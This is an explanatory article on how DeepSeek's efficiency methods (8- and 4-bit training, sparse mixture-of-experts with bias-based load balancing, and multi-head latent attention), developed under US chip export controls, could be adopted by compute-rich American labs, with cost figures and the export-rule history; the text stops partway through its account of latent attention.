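# Adoption by compute-rich AI labs of efficiency methods developed under chip restrictions

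## What are the methods, the chip limits and the labs in question?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have had to work with fewer or weaker chips than their American rivals. Several of them have published detailed accounts of how to train and run such models with less computation. The best known is DeepSeek, a lab that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Its papers are public, so an American company with many times more chips can use the same methods, and it is not obvious whether DeepSeek or the American company gains more from them.

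### How a language model uses compute

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly better. During inference, a person or program sends text to the trained model, which generates a reply one token at a time. A developer pays for training before it has a product, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users.

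Compute is the amount of computation used in training or inference, commonly counted in FLOP or chip-hours. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication, and a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. The same number of FLOP can take different numbers of chip-hours because chips differ in speed and rarely run at their maximum. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of these come from running the model forward, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

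Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The first part, attention, lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the earlier keys and mixes the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and contains most of the parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the parameter counts for a typical layer of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, as about 187 million in attention and 11.3 billion in the feed-forward network.

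Mixture-of-experts (MoE), an idea older than DeepSeek, splits that feed-forward part into many sub-networks and runs only a few for each token. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's own design, shrinks the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens that a model rereads for every token it generates. Low-precision training does most multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives cheaper training as the reason for using MoE and low precision, and cheaper inference as the reason for using MLA.

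### Measuring a saving

The usual unit for such savings is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a hypothetical example in which a 2x multiplier cuts the training cost of scoring 40% on a set of coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei writes that frontier companies regularly find multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x, and very occasionally of about 10x. Independent gains multiply, so five of 1.2x make roughly 2.5x, but two methods that cut the same waste will yield less than the product of their multipliers.

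Amodei published no data to support these sizes. His essay argues for keeping export controls, and he heads a company that competes with DeepSeek. Still, few people are better placed to know the sizes, and the definition doesn't depend on them.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, defines a lab's effective compute as its physical training compute times the efficiency gain from the methods it uses. A lab that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, measured relative to last year's methods. Epoch AI also explains that a single multiplier is enough only if a method saves the same proportion of compute at every size of training run (a scale-invariant gain). Some methods seem to save more in larger runs. When a gain is scale-dependent in this way, a small lab and a large lab get different multipliers from the same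 method.

An efficiency method's advantage also shrinks as algorithms improve. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, puts the historical pace of algorithmic progress at a halving of the necessary compute roughly every eight months, or about 2.8x a year. Amodei guessed 4x. Epoch AI's newsletter gives its writer's guess of 10x, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x, so the rate is very uncertain. At Amodei's pace, a 2x method is worth six months of ordinary progress. A lab that learns of such a method from a paper, and would otherwise have found something as good six months later, gains those six months.

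### The chip controls and the two groups of labs

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to one another. Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower interconnect and essentially the same processing power. US officials understood by December 2022 that this defeated the rule's purpose but took until October 2023 to act, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test and judged chips by total performance and performance density, which ended H800 sales, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. Nvidia's later model for China, the H20, has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance,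 according to RAND, but its fast memory suits it to inference. Washington later approved sales of the stronger H200, but a US official told Congress that very few had arrived by July 2026, Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same Hopper generation in a single quarter and stopped, Deccan Chronicle reported on November 18 in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A new rule restricting the rental of chips took effect the next day. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will serve a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

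OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are compute-rich labs, meaning they can buy or rent leading chips in very large numbers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team are restricted labs, because export controls limit what they can get. Even so, the consultancy SemiAnalysis, in figures relayed by CSIS and based on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had 50,000 Hopper chips in early 2025. Amodei guessed that the major US companies then had two or three times as many. The chip count overstates DeepSeek's computing power, however, because 30,000 of the 50,000 were H20s. If an H20 has 1/6.7 of the processing power of an H100, the whole stock was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. The largest American cluster at the time, xAI's in Memphis, had 200,000 H100s, about eight times as many. Amodei expected the difference to grow with the next generation of clusters.

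### DeepSeek-V3, the reference case

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's engineers trained it on 2,048 H800s. Pre-training, the long run of next-token prediction, took them less than two months; afterwards they extended the length of text the model can handle and then, in post-training, shaped it into an assistant. Their accounts in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* look like this:

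| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rule of thumb turns the model's size into a FLOP count:

6 × (37 × 10⁹ active parameters) × (14.8 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule counts only the active parameters, because a sub-network that does not run does no arithmetic. Counting all 671 billion would make the answer eighteen times too high. The rule ignores the work of comparing queries with keys, so the true figure is somewhat larger. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the total chip time used in pre-training gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each H800.

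The comparison with American models drew attention. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's model, and on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama's performance as comparable or worse. Some have doubted DeepSeek's numbers. Outsiders can check the parameter count, because DeepSeek published the model, but they cannot check the number of training tokens, as Amodei points out. He still takes the figures at face value.

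Amodei's own comparison is much less dramatic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that Amodei considered still better than V3, was trained nine to twelve months before the essay for "a few $10M's". With costs falling about fourfold a year, and V3 somewhat weaker, a training bill eight times smaller would have been normal, so V3 was on the trend at best. Nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce this calculation, because it uses the company's undisclosed costs and Amodei's guess at the trend. But it shows that an elevenfold saving against one American model need not mean an elevenfold saving against all of them.

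The $5.576 million is also a narrow figure, and DeepSeek's engineers were open about that. It covers the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and the trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Since it is hours multiplied by an assumed rent, it contains no salaries and not the price of buying the cluster. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the cost of making that model lies outside the sum. (CSIS lists post-training among the omissions as well, which is a slip: DeepSeek's table has a line for it, if a very small one.)

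SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone, nearly 300 times the widely quoted figure for V3. That total is no better as a price for V3, because the same servers also ran experiments, other models and a public chatbot. The smaller figure is the better measure of the methods' efficiency, provided it is compared with the cost of a single training run elsewhere. The popular comparison in early 2025, between six million dollars and the billions that American companies spend, compared one run with whole company budgets.

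### Two claims about what follows

Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, holds that the export controls spurred these methods, while Amodei and RAND's authors deny that scarcity was the main cause. The methods are public now, and what other labs can do with them does not depend on which side is right.

The first claim about the consequences is that compute-rich labs' greater computing resources multiply the benefit of these methods. CSIS says the techniques "could benefit U.S. firms more than Chinese ones", because American firms can apply them to much larger computing resources. Lin and Heim reach a similar view by distinguishing two effects of efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach an existing capability, because re-creating it takes less compute. The performance effect is that a developer can get further on the same compute budget. They argue that companies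 with hundreds of thousands of leading chips can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train still more powerful models, provided those companies had not already made the same discoveries and kept them private. People who repeat the argument tend to drop this condition.

The second claim in CSIS's study is that people will find so many more uses for cheaper AI that total demand for compute will rise. In January 2025, investors cut Nvidia's market value by more than $600 billion in a day, and much of the commentary assumed that if models need less compute, the world will need fewer chips. Many replies at the time made the same claim as the study.

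## How do low precision and sparse experts make training cheaper?

The cost of a training run in chip-hours is a fraction:

chip-hours = (FLOP per token × number of tokens) ÷ (FLOP that one chip completes in an hour)

Sparse experts reduce the number of operations needed for training, because the model runs only some of its parameters for each token. Low precision leaves that number unchanged but lets a chip complete more multiplications per second, because the numbers being multiplied are shorter. A lab that counts its compute in FLOP will therefore see no saving from low precision, even if the run finishes in two-thirds of the time. Shorter numbers also take up less memory, while a sparse model takes up more than an equally good dense model, which runs all of its parameters for every token.

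### What fewer bits buy

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In each layer, the chip multiplies a table of activations (the intermediate values for a batch of tokens) by a table of weights (the model's parameters). The backward pass adds two more multiplications of the same size. One calculates how the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, changes with the activations, and the other calculates how it changes with the weights. These rates of change are called gradients.

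A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, some store the exponent, which sets the size, and the rest store the mantissa, which holds the digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit training format, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. According to *FP8-LM* (2023), Nvidia, Arm and Intel published a specification for two 8-bit formats in September 2022: E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, with 5 and 2. Three mantissa bits allow eight steps between 1 and 2 (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on), so rounding can change a number by up to about 6%, compared with at most 0.4% in BF16. E4M3 also has a narrow range. Its exponent runs only from −6 to 8, according to a table in *Unit Scaling* (2023), so the largest number it can hold is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002.

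Chip designers accept this coarseness because circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Each number also takes half as long to move from memory to those circuits. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 989 trillion in BF16, according to *Delta-Matching* (2026). Real training runs speed up by less than this factor of two. On this generation of chips, Transformer Engine, Nvidia's software library for low-precision training, runs FP8 matrix multiplications about 1.7 times as fast as BF16 ones, and the parts of the model that stay in BF16, especially attention, do not speed up. If the multiplications that can use FP8 took 80% of a training step, making them 1.7 times as fast would make the whole step about 1.5 times as fast.

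### Why naive 8-bit training fails

Suppose that nearly all the values in a table of activations are close to 0.001 and one is 1,000. To fit the table into E4M3, the software multiplies every value by a single scaling factor, chosen so that the largest becomes 448, and divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication. Here the outlier makes the factor 0.448, so the small values become about 0.00045. That is less than half of the smallest positive number in the format, so they all round to zero.

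Many gradients are so small that they can round to zero (underflow) even without an outlier. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which gives gradients a wider range but even coarser steps.

Addition also introduces errors. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and the FP8 circuits in Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800, keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In decimal terms, if a running total has room for only four digits, adding 0.4 to 5,000 leaves it at 5,000. After a thousand such additions it is still 5,000, when it should be 5,400. In DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 terms, the largest error was nearly 2%, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

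### DeepSeek-V3's recipe

The same report describes how the engineers dealt with each of these problems. One layer goes through a training step like this:

1. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps a master copy of every weight in 32-bit FP32. The software divides the weights into blocks of 128 by 128, finds the largest absolute value in each block, and uses it to scale and round that block to E4M3.
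2. It does the same with the activations in much smaller groups, each containing 128 neighboring values of a single token.
3. The chip multiplies the two tables in FP8. After every 128 products it moves the partial sum out of the FP8 circuits and adds it to a total in FP32, applying the scaling factors on the way.
4. The result goes on to the next operation in BF16. Attention, normalization, the choice of experts, and the first and last stages of the model (which turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens) all stay in BF16 or FP32.
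5. In the backward pass the chip calculates both sets of gradients with 8-bit multiplications, again in E4M3, and the optimizer applies the resulting change to the FP32 master copy.

Small groups limit the damage from outliers. In the example above, the value of 1,000 would now spoil only the 127 other values that share its scaling factor. Small groups also made it possible to use E4M3 for gradients, because a group of 128 values usually spans a narrower range than a whole table does. The FP32 master copy preserves small changes to the weights. A typical training step changes a weight by far less than 6%, so most changes would be lost to rounding if the only copy were in E4M3.

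To test the recipe, DeepSeek's engineers trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion parameters on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss for both models, a difference the engineers attributed to the normal randomness of training. They also tried scaling the activation gradients in 128-by-128 blocks, like the weights, but the 16-billion-parameter model then diverged after about 300 billion tokens, meaning that its loss rose instead of falling. They suspect that this happened because a few tokens have much larger gradients than the others, and all the tokens in a 128-token block have to share one scaling factor.

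Both tests used far fewer tokens than the 14.8 trillion used to train V3, and DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of V3 for comparison. Later evidence makes this less of a concern. *Delta-Matching* reports that Nvidia matched BF16 with MXFP8, a related 8-bit format, in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, although Nvidia simulated the 8-bit arithmetic.

The time V3 saved is harder to determine. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the doubling of speed as theoretical. V3 ran at about 340 trillion operations per second on each H800, a sixth of the FP8 peak and about a third of the BF16 peak, so the chips spent much of their time on work other than 8-bit multiplication. Each FP8 weight takes half the memory of a BF16 weight, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out, but the FP32 master copy remains. *FP8-LM* went further by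 storing the optimizer's data in fewer bits too. It cut memory use from 16 bytes per parameter to 6, according to the survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025).

Chip makers had therefore built 8-bit training into their products two years before V3. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, acknowledge that Transformer Engine already supported FP8, but say no open large model had used it for training. The survey claims more broadly that V3 was the first success at industrial scale. The narrower claim is safer because companies with closed models seldom publish their number formats. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the earlier schemes were not good enough. None had a scaling factor for groups as small as 128 values or used E4M3 in the backward pass, and DeepSeek's engineers probably would not have written their own low-level code if an existing scheme had been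 stable enough to save money. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is consistent with the 14-bit running totals, which DeepSeek's code had to work around.

### Training in four bits

The standard four-bit format, E2M1, can represent only zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so FP4 training relies heavily on scaling factors shared by groups of values. In MXFP4, 32 values share a factor that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 values share a more precise FP8 factor, and the whole table shares an FP32 factor. Counting the group factors, each value takes 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do FP4 arithmetic at two or three times their FP8 rate, depending on the chip model, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia researchers. Hopper chips, the previous generation, have no FP4 circuits.

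The researchers needed four additions to make training stable:

- They kept about 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, in higher precision.
- They rounded gradients at random. A value of 2.3 becomes 3 with a probability of 30% and 2 otherwise, so it is right on average, whereas ordinary rounding would turn it into 2 every time and let the error build up.
- Before calculating the weight gradients, they mixed each group of 16 values with a random Hadamard transform, which spreads an outlier over the whole group. A value of 16 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of plus or minus 4. Transforming both tables in the same way makes the mixing cancel out in the product.
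- They scaled weights in square blocks. The backward pass reads the table of weights sideways, and with one-row groups the same weight would round differently in the two passes.

They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8, following DeepSeek's method for the FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse in coding, scoring 57.43% against 59.93% on HumanEval+, though the researchers suspect this difference is noise. Removing any one of the four additions partway through the run made the loss worse.

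*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, October 2026) reduced the gap. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter sparse one on a trillion tokens each, and finished less than 1.2% and 0.81% above BF16. One of their improvements was to replace the square blocks with single-row groups, so even researchers with published recipes disagree about what is essential. Keeping some layers in higher precision does seem essential, because the dense model diverged after 300 billion tokens when the team put every layer in FP4. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first, so a lab choosing between 4-bit recipes has to pay for long trial runs before it saves anything.

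The loss added by 4-bit training depends heavily on the recipe. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested 4-bit variants on an 8-billion-parameter model. After 160 billion tokens, the best variant's loss was 0.87% above that of BF16, while some others were about 4% above. The speedup can also be much smaller than the increase in peak rate. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives the peak FP4 rate of Blackwell chips as four or six times their BF16 rate, depending on the chip. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) compared a mixture of NVFP4 and FP8 with BF16 on the same data and found a speedup of only 1.11x, with a final loss of 2.3613 for the mixture and 2.3095 for BF16.

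A compute multiplier compares runs that reach the same performance, so a higher loss has to count against the speedup. In that last comparison, the BF16 run must have reached the 4-bit run's loss of 2.3613 before it finished. If it did so with more than a tenth of its steps left, the 4-bit run saved nothing. Nvidia, which sells the chips that make FP4 fast, evidently considers the tradeoff worthwhile at scale, since it used NVFP4 to pretrain *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion.

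DeepSeek has been more cautious, introducing FP4 into *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) only in post-training, and only for the expert weights and the part of attention that selects which earlier tokens to read. For the expert weights, the software rounds the FP32 master copy to MXFP4, converts the result to FP8 and multiplies in FP8. The conversion to FP8 loses nothing because the FP8 format used, E4M3, has two more exponent bits than FP4, enough to absorb the scaling factors. Training with rounded weights in this way, called quantization-aware training, adapts the model to the coarse weights it will use once deployed.

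These steps help when the model generates text, but they save neither FLOP nor time in the training passes themselves. The model generates text both for users and during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which it produces answers and learns from their scores. The chip then loads the real 4-bit weights, so there is less to store and move. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 1.55 trillion of them in the routed experts, which take about 1.55 terabytes in FP8 and 0.82 in MXFP4. DeepSeek's engineers write that current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8, although future hardware could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

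### Routing tokens to experts

Google published the modern form of sparse experts in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* in January 2017. The paper's models had up to thousands of experts, each a small feed-forward network, and a gating network (now usually called the router) that picked a few of them for each input. Google later applied the idea to transformers in GShard, which sends each token to two experts, and the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to one.

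The router stores a learned list of numbers for each expert, the same length as the list that represents a token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and turns the sum into a score. If *u* is the token, *e*ᵢ the list for expert *i*, and *K* the number of experts to run, then:

- score: *s*ᵢ = G(*u* · *e*ᵢ), where G is a function that keeps scores between 0 and 1
- selection: the *K* experts with the highest *s*ᵢ
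- output: *u* + the sum over the selected experts of *s*ᵢ × FFNᵢ(*u*)

FFNᵢ(*u*) is expert *i*'s output for the token. Adding experts while keeping *K* fixed gives the model more parameters with almost no increase in FLOP.

In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) saw two weaknesses in the earlier designs. With only 8 or 16 experts, each has to cover many unrelated subjects, and several end up learning the same common knowledge. They first split every expert into smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them. When two of 16 experts run for each token, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four means that 8 of 64 run, which gives about 4.4 billion possible combinations with the same number of parameters and the same FLOP. They also added a shared expert that runs for every token and can hold the common knowledge, so that the other experts don't need to duplicate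 it.

They tested the design on models of about 2 billion parameters, training each on the same 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | FLOP per 2,048 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.2 billion | 2.9 trillion | 2.060 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.0 billion | 2.9 trillion | 1.881 |
| GShard | 2.0 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.0 billion | 4.3 trillion | 1.808 |
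| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 2.9 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.808 |
| Dense with a feed-forward part 16 times as large | about 2 billion | 24.6 trillion | 1.806 |

The last three rows reached almost the same loss, so their FLOP counts can be compared directly. DeepSeek's design needed 5.7 times less compute than the dense model, and the enlarged GShard needed 4.2 times less. At this size, Google's published work already provided most of the saving, and DeepSeek's changes reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.35. DeepSeek ran the whole comparison itself and had every reason to tune its own design more carefully.

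The evidence for the shared expert is mixed. Adding one to GShard improved results on most benchmarks. In the finished model, replacing the shared expert with one more ordinary expert raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414, but that shows only that a model trained with a shared expert comes to depend on it. Models with one, two and four shared experts had nearly the same loss, at 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811.

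In larger models, the sparse design no longer matches a dense model of the same total size. Dai and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion tokens, and it performed about as well as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same data. The sparse model used 40.5% of the compute, a multiplier of about 2.5x, but had 2.4 times as many parameters to store. It answered more trivia questions correctly (64.8% against 59.7% on TriviaQA) but did worse on the multiple-choice exam MMLU (45.0% against 48.2%). A preliminary 145-billion-parameter version matched DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter dense model with 28.5% of the compute, a multiplier of about 3.5x.

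### Keeping the experts equally busy

Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on learns faster, which raises its scores and brings it still more tokens. In the worst case, called routing collapse, the model uses only a few experts and the others learn almost nothing. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how underused experts get too little gradient signal and overused ones become bottlenecks. These bottlenecks slow training because a large model's experts sit on different chips, and every chip has to wait for the one with the busiest expert before the next layer can start.

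The usual remedy is an extra term in the loss, called an auxiliary loss:

α × the sum over all experts of *f*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, scaled so that an even spread gives 1, and *P*ᵢ is that expert's average score. The term is large when the busiest experts also have high scores, so training pushes those scores down. The weight α sets how hard it pushes. The push is unrelated to predicting text, so even if a run of computer code belongs with one expert, the auxiliary loss will move some of it elsewhere. A small α lets the load become uneven, while a large one makes the model worse.

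In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Gao and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, replaced the extra loss with a bias *b*ᵢ for each expert. The router selects the experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ. After each batch, the software counts the tokens each expert received, then lowers *b*ᵢ by 0.001 for experts above the average and raises it by 0.001 for those below. The model combines the selected experts' outputs using the original *s*ᵢ as weights, so the bias changes which experts run but adds nothing to the gradients.

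The team compared the two approaches from scratch at two sizes. Perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, is lower in better models. The imbalance column gives the excess load of the busiest expert over the average:

| Model | Method | Perplexity | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Auxiliary loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| | Bias term | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | Auxiliary loss | 7.97 | 52% |
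| | Bias term | 7.92 | 4% |

The models predicted only very slightly better, but the load became far more even. Since the imbalance determines how long the other chips wait, the main benefit at this size is time saved. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* repeats the comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters, where the gains in quality are easier to see. Scores rose from 70.7% to 74.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 40.2% to 46.3% on the coding test HumanEval, but fell from 68.3% to 67.2% on MMLU.

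An older alternative, Expert Choice, balances the load perfectly by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens. Wang and colleagues object that whether an expert selects a given token depends on later tokens, so the model can learn to infer the next token from the routing instead of predicting it from the earlier text. They calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two per token could leak 50 bits of information per token, more than enough to identify the next one.

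DeepSeek calls its load-balancing method "auxiliary-loss-free," but V3 and V4 both keep a small auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single piece of text.

### One token through DeepSeek-V3

A token reaches one of V3's expert layers as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router calculates 256 scores, one for each routed expert, adds the biases and selects the top eight (from at most four machines, to limit traffic between them). The shared expert runs as well, so nine experts process the token. Each contains three tables of weights measuring 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters. The layer has:

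- 257 × 44 million ≈ 11.3 billion feed-forward parameters in total
- 9 × 44 million ≈ 396 million that run for this token

The experts that run for a given token make up 3.5% of the total. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the forward pass through them takes about 0.8 billion FLOP, compared with 22.6 billion if all 257 ran. The next token may go to eight completely different experts.

V3 has 61 layers. The first three use an ordinary feed-forward network of 396 million parameters instead of experts, and each later layer runs the same number of feed-forward parameters per token, for a total of about 24 billion across all layers. Attention has no experts and always runs in full, which adds 187 million parameters per layer, or about 11 billion. Adding the model's input and output stages gives the published figure of 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion.

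For training, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 = 222 billion FLOP per token. Zhao and colleagues put the full figure at about 250 billion for texts of 4,096 tokens. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need about 6 × 671 = 4,026 billion, sixteen times as much. V3's compute multiplier is smaller than that, because a dense model of that size, trained on the same tokens, would probably be better than V3. Controlled comparisons by Dai and colleagues gave multipliers between 2.5x and 5.7x at equal performance. Zhao and colleagues also cite the dense Llama 3.1 405B, which needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, nearly ten times V3's figure. This compares finished products, so better data and other improvements at DeepSeek account for an unknown part of the difference.

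Training time falls less than FLOP, because tokens have to be sent to the chips that hold their experts and back. The model also needs a lot of memory. Any token may need any expert, so all 671 billion parameters have to be available at every step. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes.

Sparse models can also be unstable. DeepSeek's engineers ran into sudden jumps in the loss while training V4, whose larger version has 384 routed experts per layer and runs six of them for each token. They traced the jumps to outliers in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Going back to an earlier state of the model helped only until the next jump. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two fixes. The first chooses each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This adds about 20% to the training time while it is on, so the software uses it only for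 a period after a jump. The second caps certain values inside the experts at 10. The engineers write that they don't fully understand why either fix works.

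## How does compressing attention make long inputs cheaper?

Sparse experts and low precision reduce the computing resources needed for every token, however long the text is. But the work attention does for each new token grows with the number of tokens before it. This work is trivial for a short question, but for a coding agent with a large repository in its context, attention can take more computation than the rest of the model combined.

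### Two costs that grow with length

Each layer runs attention in many parallel heads, and each head has its own query, key and value for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each of its 61 layers. Suppose it used ordinary full attention, with 128 numbers in every key and every value. For each earlier token the model would then need:

128 heads × (128 + 128) numbers × 61 layers ≈ 2.0 million numbers

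For each new token, the model uses each number in one multiplication and one addition, which takes about 4.0 million FLOP per earlier token. The computation with V3's parameters takes about 74 billion FLOP per new token at any input length. Attention would match that at about 18,500 tokens and take seven times as much at 128,000, the longest input V3 accepts. The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples it.

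The second problem is memory. At two bytes each, the same 2.0 million numbers take up 4.0 MB per token, or 512 GB for 128,000 tokens. An H800 has 80 GB, so the KV cache for one conversation that long would fill more than six chips, not counting the model's weights. Software could recompute the keys and values instead of storing them, but it would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

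Reading such a cache takes far longer than doing the arithmetic on it. An H100 can perform about 300 BF16 operations in the time it needs to read one byte from memory, and full attention performs only one operation per byte. Zhao and colleagues identify reading from memory as the main bottleneck when a model generates text. Engineers reduce this problem for the weights by batching, which lets the chip read the weights once and use them for many users' tokens. Batching doesn't help with the cache, because every user has a different one. Serving systems therefore devote most of their remaining memory to the cache, according to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for inference. A smaller cache lets each chip serve more users at once.

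### Older remedies

Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed multi-query attention in 2019. Each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one key and one value per token. In a model with 128 heads, this makes the cache 128 times smaller but reduces accuracy somewhat. In 2023, Google researchers published a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares a key and a value. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in eight groups, so its cache is 16 times smaller than it would be with full attention.

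Sliding windows keep only the most recent tokens, so both costs stop growing once the text is longer than the window. Longformer, a 2020 design from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-known example. Zhao and colleagues argue that discarding older tokens weakens a model's reasoning over long texts. With any of these designs, engineers can also store the cache in fewer bits.

Most of this work came from American labs, so they had several ways to shrink the cache before DeepSeek published anything on the subject.

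### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced MLA with its V2 model in 2024. All the heads in a layer calculate their keys and values from the same description of a token, so storing 128 separate versions is wasteful. MLA stores one short summary instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out the steps:

1. A token reaches the layer as a list *h* of 7,168 numbers. The model multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the latent vector *c*, which has 512 numbers.
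2. A second matrix turns *h* into a positional key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. The model rotates this key by an angle that depends on the token's position, a technique called RoPE (rotary positional embedding), so that its match with a query depends on the distance between the two tokens.
3. The software stores only the latent vector and the positional key, 576 numbers in all.
4. To process a later token, each head can rebuild its own key and value by multiplying *c* by two more learned matrices, *U* for the key and *V* for the value.

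Rebuilding a key for every earlier token and every head would be very slow. A rearrangement avoids it:

*q* · (*U* *c*) = (*U*ᵀ *q*) · *c*

The left side rebuilds the key and compares it with the query *q*. The right side gets the same result by transforming the query once and comparing it directly with the stored vectors. For values, the model similarly mixes the latent vectors first and then multiplies the mixture by *V* once. In effect, the software merges the rebuilding step into the matrices that handle the query and the output.

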